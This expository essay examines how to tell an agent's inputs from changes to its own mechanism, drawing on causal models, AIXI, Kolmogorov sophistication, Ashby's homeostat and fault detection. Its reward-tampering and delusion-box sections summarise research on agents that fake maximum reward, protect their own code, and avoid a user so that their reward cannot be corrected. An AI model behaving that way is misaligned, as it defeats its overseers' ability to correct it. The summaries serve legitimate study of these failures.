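When the experimenter reverses the cheese rule, Ũ changes, g stays the same, and the mouse's rule becomes "always go left". A surgeon might produce the same rule by altering the mouse's brain, but the surgery would replace the equation for D̃ with a constant. If the cheese later goes back to the right, the mouse that learned will go right again, while the altered mouse will keep going left.

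This adds precision, but the same question then arises about g. A drug might change how the mouse learns, which means changing g, without changing the mouse's present rule. To describe the drug, the modeller would need a mechanism variable for g, and then perhaps another for whatever determines that one. The graph also doesn't represent why anyone changed the cheese. If an experimenter moves it to train the mouse into a harmful habit, the change still works through g.

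### Thermostats and frozen policies

The thermostat described earlier seems to act for a purpose. To test whether it is an agent, Kenton and colleagues suppose that somebody changes the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the device on below 20 degrees, making a cold room colder. Because it does not adapt, it is not an agent by their definition. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and counts as an agent.

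The same applies to many systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Retraining in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, but a policy that no longer changes after training generally does not count as one by itself. The paper concedes that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but argues that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them.

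As with turning the dial, whether a change is an intrusion then depends on where the agent's boundary is. When an engineer rewires the thermostat to suit a new heater, the change is part of how the agent works if the agent includes the designers, and an intrusion otherwise.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a more general dependence on the modeller's choice of variables. In one of their examples, somebody draws up a blueprint for a thermometer, a workshop builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision and correctness as the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness instead. Each description is reasonable for the variables it includes.

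The algorithm also fails to separate a human and a robot that share the same utility. It assigns all their decisions to one agent, because its simplifying assumptions rule such cases out. So it cannot yet reliably find the boundary between two agents who are working together, which is one of the cases where the boundary matters.

### The objection that "mechanism" is only a label

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, raise a more basic objection. Kenton's definition relies on some variables being mechanisms but does not explain what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included.

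In this example, which also uses a mouse, cheese appears on the left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where it is, then goes towards it or away from it. A modeller can draw the cheese's position, S, as an ordinary variable that influences both the mouse's movement and its success. But S also fixes how movement leads to success, since going left succeeds only if the cheese is on the left. The modeller could therefore call S the mechanism of success, and call the mouse's response to it a change of decision rule. This changes only the labels, not the causal structure, yet the algorithm now identifies an agent where it found none before.

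Repeated episodes provide part of a reply. If the cheese's position varies between episodes and the mouse sees it each time, S is an ordinary variable, and the mouse's rule, "go towards the cheese", stays the same. To find out whether the mouse is an agent, an experimenter would have to make a more lasting change, such as making the cheese disappear whenever the mouse moves towards it, and see whether the mouse learns to move away. A graph with no mechanism variables does not describe that experiment, so the algorithm may fail to find an agent in the graph because information is missing, not because its verdict is arbitrary.

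The reply works best when episodes have clear beginnings and ends and learning happens only between them. A mouse on ice that could see the cheese before choosing would cope with a single unusual episode by going left when the cheese was on the left, and would get it with probability 0.75. The experimenter would call this a response to an input, whereas a mouse that needed fifty episodes to reach the same choice has changed its rule. If an animal learns continuously, someone has to choose how long an episode lasts, and that choice affects what counts as a mechanism.

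There is also evidence that the labels are useful. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that earlier researchers had proposed training on predicted clicks. The predictions would use a model of the user's initial opinions, so the system would have no incentive to change those opinions. But if the developers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to content will change the predictions and therefore the system's policy. This need not happen if they build the model another way. The ordinary graph is the same in both cases, and only the arrows between mechanisms show the difference.

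MacDermott and colleagues avoid the labels by measuring something else. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, asks how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal. For the mouse that sees the cheese, let success be worth +1 and failure −1. They consider a family of predictions, one for each level of competence, each as random as that level of competence allows:

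P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

A higher β means a more competent mouse. If the mouse actually goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting prediction has β = ln 2, which gives exactly 0.8. The score is the average log-probability of this prediction, less that of a coin toss:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

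MEG gives the same result whether or not anybody labels the mechanisms, and it measures degrees, whereas the earlier definition gives only a yes or no. But in the mouse-on-ice example, the clockwork mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69, the same as the mouse that learns, because always going right is the best policy under the usual rule. After the cheese rule is reversed, the clockwork mouse does as badly as possible and still scores 0.69, because the standard measure treats perfect failure like perfect success. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. That version would show that the clockwork mouse hadn't adapted, but only if somebody changed the cheese rule and measured again.

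"Measuring Goal-Directedness" says the main drawback of its measure, MEG, is that it describes behaviour under the conditions observed and may not carry over to others. The paper suggests that changing those conditions, as Kenton's method does, could help separate real goals from apparent ones. MEG also depends on the choice of variables. It answers the objection about labels, but only by setting aside the difference between a changed event and a changed rule.

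### AIXI and the anvil

Unlike a mechanised graph, AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, has no variable for the agent's own decision rule on which somebody could intervene. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000. At each step it outputs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could have produced its percepts so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical standard.

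With h for the history so far, a for an action and e for a percept containing reward r, the value of a history is roughly

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e | h, a) [r + V(hae)]

The term V(hae) contains another maximum, which contains another, and so on to the end of the period AIXI plans for. The formula therefore assumes that the same maximising program will choose every later action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to alter the player. AIXI receives everything as a percept, so in the terms used here it can receive inputs but cannot be modified.

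Researchers call one consequence the anvil problem, after the case of an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer. Suppose that pressing a button pays 0.1 at once and damages the agent's program, so that it will only ever wait. In the next step, working pays 1 and waiting pays 0. An agent that assumes its program will stay intact calculates:

press the button: 0.1 + max(1, 0) = 1.1

leave it alone: 0 + max(1, 0) = 1

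It presses the button and ends up with 0.1.

AIXI can represent some of the effects of a change to itself as a change in the world. One of its hypotheses might be that after the button is pressed, it gets no reward whatever it does. This predicts the same loss but attributes it to the wrong source, much as an unmeasured nutrient could be mistaken for a mutation in the bacteria. The hypothesis is also hard to learn from experience, because the relevant experience comes only after the damage.

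### Letting the environment rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, change the formula so that the environment returns a piece of code along with each observation. That code is the agent's program for the next step. In place of the inner maximum, the agent uses the action that the returned code c would choose. Leaving out the weights that the paper puts on future steps, the value of an action becomes

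V(h, a) = Σ P(o, c | h, a) [u(h′) + V(h′, c(h′))]

where o is the observation, h′ is the history extended by one step, and u is the utility in the agent's original code. With this formula the button is worth 0.1 + 0 = 0.1, because the damaged code will wait, and the agent leaves it alone.

Ring and Orseau also study agents that can alter their own inputs. They give the agent a delusion box, which stands between the world and the agent's senses and changes observations in any way the agent programs it to. A reinforcement-learning agent will set the box to report the maximum reward of 1. If P is the probability it gives to such a box existing, and r̄ is the average reward it expects without using one, then using the box is worth more than P and not using it is worth less than 1 − P(1 − r̄). The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

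P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For an average reward of 0.5, this happens once P exceeds two thirds. By similar arguments, an agent that seeks a fixed goal and one that tries to predict its observations will also use the box. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of the world will avoid using it constantly, since it learns nothing from doctored observations.

The two dangers interact because an agent with a delusion box can have maximum reward for as long as its code survives, which leaves only the code to protect. Ring and Orseau show, for a special case in which the only alternative to the original code is a trivial program, that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like a survival agent, whose sole aim is to keep its code unchanged. (They give supporting arguments for these results, but full proofs for only some.) In one environment, a certain action deletes the agent's program for one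 step and then restores it. The survival agent eventually stops taking that action for good, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a measure of intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, can modify it, and limits it in time and space. Wyeth and Hutter describe the most extreme version, in which the agent is simply a collection of bits on the environment's tape. They grant that this version seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. It also removes the distinction between input and modification, because a new observation and a rewritten program are both changes to bits on the tape, and nothing else in the model makes either one an input.

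### Putting AIXI inside its world

Most work on this problem tries to keep more of AIXI's structure. It belongs to the study of embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the environment they act on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents the subject as a central puzzle about agency and intelligence, and mostly does not try to tie it directly to particular failures of AI systems. The problem with AIXI is likewise a gap in a theory rather than a prediction that real machines will drop anvils on themselves.

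*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI also cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI, so the gap is not limited to damage. AIXI's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities a program can approach from below without ever knowing how close it has come. AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable, so no environment that contains it is among those hypotheses.

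Wyeth and Hutter analyse what may be the most obvious repair, which they call joint AIXI. It treats its own actions as part of the world to be explained, predicting them together with its percepts as one sequence produced by one set of rules. They test it in a simple environment where each percept repeats the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts falls towards zero, while the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns never falls below a fixed positive level. This happens because joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which rules are in force, so a sufficiently irregular series of actions can mislead it.

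This result is limited because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never pick such a series itself. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that a standard correction, which makes the probabilities add up to one, lets the model learn any deterministic environment in its class. It is not known whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance.

They think better of reflective AIXI, a version whose hypotheses include machines with access to an oracle. It can consider worlds that contain agents like itself, and a program can approximate it with increasing accuracy. But it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own program. A related design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. That seems closer to what is needed to solve the anvil problem, since an agent unsure of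 its future policy could in principle assign some probability to that policy being damaged.

### Tampering with a reward function or with its inputs

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, start from the idea that an agent can in principle modify itself if it is part of its environment and has something like arms and fingers. Such an agent might have reason to alter its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into the number the agent tries to maximise. Later work applies the distinction between input and mechanism to this program.

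Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward at time t as

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the parameter that fixes which reward function is in force. Reward-function tampering means inappropriately influencing Θ. Reward-input tampering means inappropriately influencing the information about S that reaches the function. A robot that edited the scoring program would be doing the former, and one that held a picture of a clean room in front of its camera would be doing the latter. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is a case of input tampering.

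In the main example, the agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there. One parameter sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock, and each is either +1 or −1. They start out wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks, but the user corrects them if the agent visits the user's square. The agent can also switch each parameter itself by stepping on that parameter's square. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the total reward would be 1 − 2 = −1 under the correct parameters and 3 if both were set to +1.

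What the agent does depends on which reward function it uses to judge the future.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Behaviour in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | whichever function is in force at the time | sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything |
| Current function, plans for later changes | its present function | avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignores later changes | its present function | accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
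| Direct learner | its best estimate of what the user intends | visits the user, then gathers diamonds |

The agent that gathers rocks judges every future by its present reward function. It foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop gathering rocks, so it keeps away from the user. Under the candidate answer, the user's correction is an intrusion because it changes a parameter from outside. The agent successfully defends itself against this intrusion, and so it pursues the wrong goal indefinitely. Everitt and colleagues do not conclude that an agent should always accept changes, since protecting the reward function from accidents may sometimes matter more than letting the user alter it.

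Judging the future by the present reward function helps against function tampering, under some assumptions. The reward function must not affect the world directly, as it would if others could see it and treated the agent differently because of it. It must depend only on the state of the world, and for the agent that plans for later changes, it must also carry no information about how the world will develop. But the approach does not by itself prevent input tampering. An agent may leave its reward function untouched and still prefer a future in which that function receives false readings. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite its own code, already used its present reward function in this way, and Ring and Orseau note that this approach would not stop an agent from using the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat the two problems separately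 and combine the remedies.

Some cases are harder to classify because an input can change the process. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists four parts of the reward process that an agent might interfere with: the feedback used to train the reward function, the observations the function receives, its code, and the memory that holds the result. Feedback is an input to the training process, but it determines what the reward function will be, so Everitt and colleagues classify tampering with it as function tampering. They also cite a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. The moves enter the game as ordinary inputs, but a capable agent could use them to rewrite the score.

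Even in the simple grid, the distinction depends on information outside the grid. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard description of the agent's decision problem cannot show whether function tampering has occurred. There, the parameters are just more features of the world that the agent's movements can change. Stepping on one of those squares alters a reward function only if somebody has specified that the square is part of one, and it is tampering only if the user was relying on the agent to stay away.

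## Program and data, parameter and state

In the Super Mario bug, a player's ordinary moves end up as code that the game runs. This can happen because computers store instructions and data in the same form, as strings of digits. Computability theory, which studies what computers can calculate in principle, shows that a programmer can turn any program into data for another program, or build some of the data into the program, without changing the output. In the theory of dynamical systems, which describes how quantities change over time, a modeller can do much the same with parameters and states. Both results pose a problem for the candidate answer, which needs a fixed line between the rule F with its parameters θ and the values that F acts on.

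### Turning programs into data and data into programs

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. Because each table is a finite text, all the machines fit into one numbered list, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can do the work of every machine on the list. Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, writes the rule of this universal machine as

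U(⟨i, p⟩) = Tᵢ(p)

where ⟨i, p⟩ is one string that contains both the number of a machine and the data for it. U works out the table of machine i from its number and then follows that table on p.

Suppose T₅ doubles a number and T₈ squares it. Then U gives 6 for ⟨5, 3⟩ and 9 for ⟨8, 3⟩. To get squares, the owner of T₅ would have to rebuild its mechanism, while the owner of U would only have to type 8 instead of 5. The formula has the same form as the one for switch variables, but here nobody has to choose the possible rules beforehand, because the list already contains every rule a computer could follow.

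Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the exchange also works in the opposite direction. His s-m-n theorem concerns a program with m + n inputs. It guarantees that one can build the first m inputs into the program and leave the other n free. Let φₑ be the function that program number e computes. With one input of each sort, there is a computable function s such that

φₖ(y) = φₑ(x, y), where k = s(e, x)

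for every x and y. The function s takes the old program and the value x, and returns a new program that needs only y.

For example, suppose program e reads x, reads y and prints x × y. Given e and x = 3, s can replace the instruction "read x" with "set x to 3". The new program triples any number it receives, and the 3, once an input, is now part of its rule. Gluing the thermostat's dial at 22 would do the same to G(T, d), leaving a device with the response function g₂₂(T).

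The two results undo each other. Using s to build the number 5 into the universal machine gives a program that doubles numbers, as T₅ does. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) describes the usual distinction, in which the program specifies a class of patterns and the data specify one member of it, and credits Turing with observing that this distinction "is not fundamental".

The distinction can still be useful in practice, because both theorems concern only which outputs go with which inputs, not who has access to what. A cash machine reads the withdrawal amount from a keypad and keeps the daily limit in its own memory. Mathematically, the limit could be another input, but customers cannot type it in.

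The theorems do show that the classification depends on the level of description. When malicious software rewrites part of a word processor, the word processor follows a new rule. The chip underneath still executes instructions as before, so for the chip the malicious software was an input. Always choosing the lowest level would not help, because the laws of physics stay the same whatever happens to a computer or a cell, and a test at that level would never find an intrusion.

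### The shortest description as a dividing line

Even if a programmer can draw the line between program and data anywhere, one place might be better than the others. Moshe Koppel's measure of sophistication, developed in the 1980s from an idea of Andrei Kolmogorov's, uses the shortest description to find that place.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Such a program often has two natural parts. In one of Vitányi's examples, a string repeats the same pair of digits. The first part of its description is a small machine that repeats the pair, and the second is the number of repeats. For a series of planetary observations, the first part would contain the laws of gravity and the second would contain the measurement errors.

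*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) gives a precise definition using sets. Let S be a set of strings that includes x. Describing x by way of S takes K(S) bits to specify the set, and a further log₂|S| bits to pick x out of it. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) that satisfies

K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c

where c is a small allowance. The description as a whole must therefore be nearly as short as possible, and among those that are, the definition selects the one with the simplest set.

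Suppose somebody tosses a coin 500 times and writes each result twice, making a string of 1,000 digits. Its shortest description will almost certainly take about 500 bits. Three possible sets give the following totals.

| Set | Bits for the set | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 digits | few | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Those in which every digit comes twice | few | 500 | about 500 |
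| This string alone | about 500 | 0 | about 500 |

The first description is too long. The other two are short enough, and the second has the simpler set. The rule "write each digit twice" therefore counts as program and the 500 tosses count as data. A plain record of coin tosses has high complexity but almost no sophistication. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes the original explanation that the description of a random string's structure is empty. Researchers still use sophistication to separate structure from randomness. According to *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026), it is needed because Kolmogorov complexity mixes the two.

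Universal machines are a problem here too. Vitányi proves that if any program may serve as the first part, every string has a sophistication of about zero, because one can always choose U as the program and move everything else, including the rule about writing digits twice, into the data. U has a fixed length, so this adds only a constant to the description.

To prevent this, Vitányi admits only total programs, which finish on every input. U is not total, because some of the programs it imitates run forever. With this restriction, describing strings by sets, by probability distributions or by total functions gives the same sophistication up to a logarithmic term. This agreement suggests the split is not arbitrary, but it depends on excluding universal machines, which made the split movable.

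The split is also sensitive to the allowance c. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) discusses how a small change in c can greatly change the result. A variant, coarse sophistication, turns the allowance into a penalty, but its value may depend sharply on the penalty's weight. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) proposes a version that doesn't require choosing an allowance or a weight.

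No program can compute sophistication in general. Vitányi proves that for every length there are strings in which nearly all the information counts as program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that nobody can identify a particular one, because of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the limits of proof. The paper also criticizes sophistication for allowing unlimited computing time, which makes many seemingly complex objects count as simple.

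For the question about agents, the most serious problem is that sophistication separates the regular from the accidental, but the candidate answer must separate what belongs to the agent from what reaches it. Suppose somebody records a thermostat's sensor and heater for a year, in a place where the temperature follows the same cycle every day. The cycle is regular, so it goes into the program part of the record's shortest description, although it reached the thermostat as input. If a loose wire once reversed the heater for a minute, the reversal goes into the data part, although it was a change to the mechanism.

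### Ashby's machine with input

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, approached the question through systems that change over time. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he defines a "machine with input" as a set of rules for getting from each state to the next and a parameter that selects which rule applies. One of his examples has four states, a to d, and three rules, and its parameter could be a lever with one position for each rule.

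| Lever | From a | From b | From c | From d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | c | d | d | b |
| Position 2 | b | a | d | c |
| Position 3 | d | c | d | b |

With the lever in position 1, the machine starts at a and goes to c, then d, then b. In position 2, it alternates between a and b. Ashby warns that "change" can mean two very different things here. The machine changes state through its own working, while the experimenter or some other outside factor changes which rule it follows.

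In the equation n′ = n + a, n is the state, because the equation gives its next value, n′. The parameter is a, which appears only on the right, and someone has to supply its value before n′ can be calculated.

Ashby also equates the parameter, as something that can vary, with the machine's input, so he draws the line in a different place from the candidate answer. For the thermostat, the temperature at the sensor and the dial setting would both be parameters, and therefore inputs. In a living thing, he extends the input to "all variables whose change directly affects the organism", which would include poison as well as food.

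His account of joining machines together is closer to the idea of intrusion. He excludes cases like two cars locked together after an accident, because the process changes the cars too much. He wants a connection that leaves each machine the same as it was before, and concludes that each must then affect the other only through the other's input. This criterion for harmless contact does not depend on preferences, but it requires the modeller to know already which parts of a machine are its inputs.

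Ashby's earlier book, *Design for a Brain* (1952), describes the same contrast as a change of state versus a change of field. A system's field is the pattern of paths it would follow from all its possible states. Pushing a pendulum changes its state, while lengthening its string from 40 to 60 centimetres changes its field. Ashby also gives a medical example, in which a healthy person drinks 100 grams of glucose and their blood glucose rises and then falls. In a person with diabetes, it can start at the same level but rise much higher, so the field is different.

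A flash of light is harder to classify. Ashby treats it as a brief change of parameter. While the flash lasts, a different field carries the animal away from its resting state, and afterwards the old field returns and brings the animal back. On this account, the flash differs from a brain lesion mainly in how soon its effect on the field ends.

Ashby also allows a description in which the field never changes. If the experimenter's switch is counted as one of the system's variables, choosing another setting means starting this larger system from a different state. According to Ashby, any quantity that stays constant for a period may count "indifferently" as inside or outside the system during that period.

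### Adaptation as a change of parameter

Ashby wanted to explain how a kitten that at first behaves chaotically near a fire comes to behave sensibly, if its brain is a machine that obeys fixed laws. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (Ashby, 1947), he had noted a widespread belief that no machine could both obey fixed laws and reorganise itself. He answered in the later book that a system changes its way of behaving only if some parameter changes. When an animal adapts without outside help, the parameters that change must be inside it.

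To test the idea, Ashby built a machine called the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the position of each magnet affected the electric currents that moved the others. Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions that set the strength and direction of the currents. The four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and he took their values from a table of random numbers. While a magnet stayed near the centre, its switch did not move. If the magnet swung about 45 degrees away, the switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back.

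In a test with one unit, an operator reversed a connection by hand and the magnet swung away. The switch moved on one step, and the new setting happened to work. When the operator reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth brought the magnet back. Ashby compared this with an aircraft's automatic pilot. An ordinary one connected backwards to the wing controls would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. A homeostat would make the roll worse only until its switches began to move, and would then step through settings until one worked.

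Somebody who watches only the four magnets sees their rule change several times, while somebody who also records the four switches sees eight variables that follow one rule throughout. Ashby thought this could reconcile people who believed living things are strictly determined with people who believed they can change spontaneously.

The candidate answer gives a sensible result for this machine. The operator's reversal and the movement of the switch both change how the magnets respond, but only the reversal is an intrusion, because the switch moves as part of the machine's own working. As with the thermostat's dial, the result depends on where the boundary is, in this case on whether it includes the switches.

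Ashby (1962) argued in *Principles of the self-organizing system* that, strictly speaking, no system organises itself. As Cosma Shalizi summarises the argument in his notes, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a system whose rule depends on its present state really has a different, more complicated rule that never changes. If an outside input changes the rule, the system is not organising itself, and if we include the source of that input in the system, the larger system again has an unchanging rule. Shalizi does not think most people mean this by self-organisation. Still, the argument is a problem for anyone who defines learning as a process changing its own mechanism, because in a complete enough description, a learner has one fixed mechanism and a changing state. Some neural networks learn by changing their state while their weights stay fixed.

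### Parameters as states that hardly move

There is a standard way to include a parameter in the state. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) starts from a system whose state x changes at a rate that depends on x and on a parameter μ:

dx/dt = f(x, μ)

Adding a second equation makes μ a state variable that does not move:

dμ/dt = 0

This changes no prediction about x. The next step is to let μ move slowly:

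dμ/dt = ε g(x, μ)

where ε is a small positive number and g describes how μ drifts. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) describes this way of including slow parameters as "entirely standard". Its main use is in studying sudden shifts, which can happen when a slowly drifting parameter passes a threshold.

The procedure also works in reverse. *Slow Invariant Manifolds of Slow-Fast Dynamical Systems* (2020) shows that as ε goes to zero, the slow variable becomes a constant parameter of the fast system. The smaller ε is, the more the slow variable behaves like a parameter.

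Suppose that x is multiplied at each step by a number a, which starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.001 per step. Treating a as constant overestimates x by about 5 per cent after ten steps, which may be acceptable. After 400 steps a is 0.5, and treating it as constant would be a serious mistake. *Non-equilibrium transitions in multiscale systems with a bifurcating slow manifold* (2017) notes that, with finite ε, the system does not follow the simplified picture exactly, and its stability does not change exactly where that picture predicts.

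Ashby observed that every experiment assumes some time scale. Someone studying a bee's flights for an hour ignores its wingbeats as too fast and its ageing as too slow. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) gives examples of biological systems with both fast and slow parts, such as the firing of neurons and the slower signals that control it, or the course of a virus and the spread of influenza through a population. The same process can be fast in one study and slow in another. The course of one person's infection is fast for someone modelling an epidemic over a winter, but slow for someone modelling a few seconds in one cell.

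Time scale gives the distinction a measurable basis, as in the earlier case of the mouse that returned to the squares many times, but it does not always agree with the candidate answer. A window left open all winter changes a thermostat's input for as long as a turned dial changes its setting. A drug that blocked an enzyme for one minute would alter a cell's mechanism more briefly than a meal alters its state. The speed of the change does not settle the question either, since an electrician can swap two wires in a moment and the effect lasts for years.

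### The same path from a new rule and from chosen inputs

A simple equation shows how far inputs can imitate a change of rule:

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

Let x be the number of milligrams of a drug in a patient's blood. A fraction a of the drug remains after each hour, and u is the amount somebody adds, or removes if u is negative. At first a is 0.9 and x is 10.

If a second drug speeds up the breakdown and cuts a to 0.5, the amount falls to 5 after one hour and 2.5 after two. But a doctor could leave a at 0.9 and get the same amounts by filtering out 4 milligrams in the first hour and 2 in the second, since 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 and 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. A record of x alone would not show which had happened.

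The difference appears when the patient starts with 20 milligrams.

| Treatment | Start | After one hour | After two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cut to 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| a = 0.9, removing 4 and then 2 | 20 | 14 | 10.6 |
| a = 0.9, removing 0.4x each hour | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Repeating the recorded inputs no longer works, because the doctor chose them for a different starting amount. The third treatment does work, from any starting amount. In general, somebody who wants a system with the factor a to behave as if the factor were a′ can use the input

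u(t) = (a′ − a)·x(t)

To do this, the filter has to measure x every hour and calculate how much to remove. In causal terms, this is a soft intervention on u, which now depends on x, and it amounts to adding a new part to the mechanism. For the patient's body alone, a is still 0.9 and the filter supplies inputs. The body and filter together follow the rule x(t + 1) = 0.5·x(t), as if the breakdown had sped up.

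The imitation works here because the input acts directly on the only state variable and the filter measures x accurately and without delay. If the patient's level of some enzyme also mattered and no input could affect it, no choice of u could reproduce every change in how that level behaves.

Even so, the example reveals a gap in the candidate answer. Someone who could continuously observe an agent's state and choose each input in response might make the agent behave as though they had rewritten its rule, even though every influence still counted as intake. The candidate answer would have to apply to the whole arrangement, including the feedback from the agent's state to its inputs.

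### Additive and multiplicative faults

Engineers have to make this distinction when a machine develops a fault. *Exploiting Particle Swarm Optimization in Multiple Faults Fuzzy Detection* (2012) describes additive faults as unwanted signals at the input, and multiplicative faults as changes to the system model, usually to its parameters. In the notation of the drug example, an additive fault f gives a·x + u + f, and a multiplicative fault δ gives (a + δ)·x + u.

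An unwanted input and a changed parameter can have very different consequences. With a = 0.9, a constant unwanted input changes the level at which x settles but doesn't stop it from settling. If a fault raises a to 1.1, any positive x grows without limit unless somebody intervenes.

Mathematically, though, a multiplicative fault is the same as an additive fault of size δ·x. *Distributed Multiple Fault Detection and Estimation in DC Microgrids* (2025) uses this equivalence to study small local power networks. It considers faults that reduce an inductance to a fifth of its proper value, or a capacitance to 60 per cent. It rewrites these faults as added terms and shows that detectors for other kinds of fault can in principle detect them too. This helps an engineer who only needs an alarm, but the alarm alone does not identify the kind of fault.

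The two kinds of fault are difficult to separate when they act through the same part of the system. If x is 10 and the next value is 4 too low, the cause could be f = −4, δ = −0.4, or a combination such as f = −2 and δ = −0.2. According to *Multiple Faults Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2020), the estimate of each fault in such cases affects the estimate of the other.

A controller that keeps the output steady makes this worse. If it adjusts u to hold x at a target, it needs u = x − a·x when nothing is wrong.

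| Condition | Input needed to hold x at 10 | Input needed to hold x at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1 | 2 |
| Additive, f = −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Multiplicative, a cut to 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

At a target of 10, the output looks normal with either fault. The input shows that something is wrong, but it is 5 in both cases, so the engineer has to change the target to find out which fault it is. Some faults cannot be detected without the right input. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) models a fault that multiplies the command to an actuator, such as a motor, by some factor. A motor that delivers only 60 per cent of each command behaves normally as long as the command is zero.

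For this reason, engineers sometimes add test signals. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) describes a feedback-controlled system whose normal operation did not reliably show which of several candidate models was correct. The paper's method added a small input, chosen to disturb the system as little as possible, and identified the correct model after 400 time steps.

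Identifying a fault can take much longer than detecting it. *Diagnosability and detectability of multiple faults in nonlinear models* (2017) tests six cases involving three possible faults, alone or in pairs, with a check every half second. Detection took half a second or less in every case. Identifying the faults took between 1.5 and 3 seconds in five cases and 11 seconds in the other, which had the same pair of faults as one of the quicker cases, but with one of the two larger.

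Engineers also have a nominal model, which the candidate answer lacks, that specifies how a healthy machine should behave. If the nominal value of a is 0.9, a drop to 0.5 is a fault, but the same change is an improvement if the designers make it themselves because they want x to fall faster. The equations are identical in both cases, and only the designers' intentions distinguish them.

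## Causes that trigger behaviour and causes that shape it

A rat's training explains why it presses a lever when a light comes on, much as a thermostat's design explains why it switches on a heater. The American philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory of behaviour on this kind of history, which covers how a system came to be designed or trained. He presented the theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and returned to the subject in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) and *Triggering and Structuring Causes* (2010).

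Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is an event or condition that an effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever makes the triggering cause produce that effect. When somebody moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

Lockery and Stich's *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989) describes a house where the garage door opens as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in the thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. This explains what triggered the opening, but a visitor might still wonder why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke.

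### One event in both roles

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that a cause is structuring only relative to a particular effect. The person who connected a thermostat to a heater structured the thermostat's later responses to cold, but the same act also triggered the thermostat's becoming connected. Triggering causes therefore can't simply be equated with inputs, or structuring causes with modifications.

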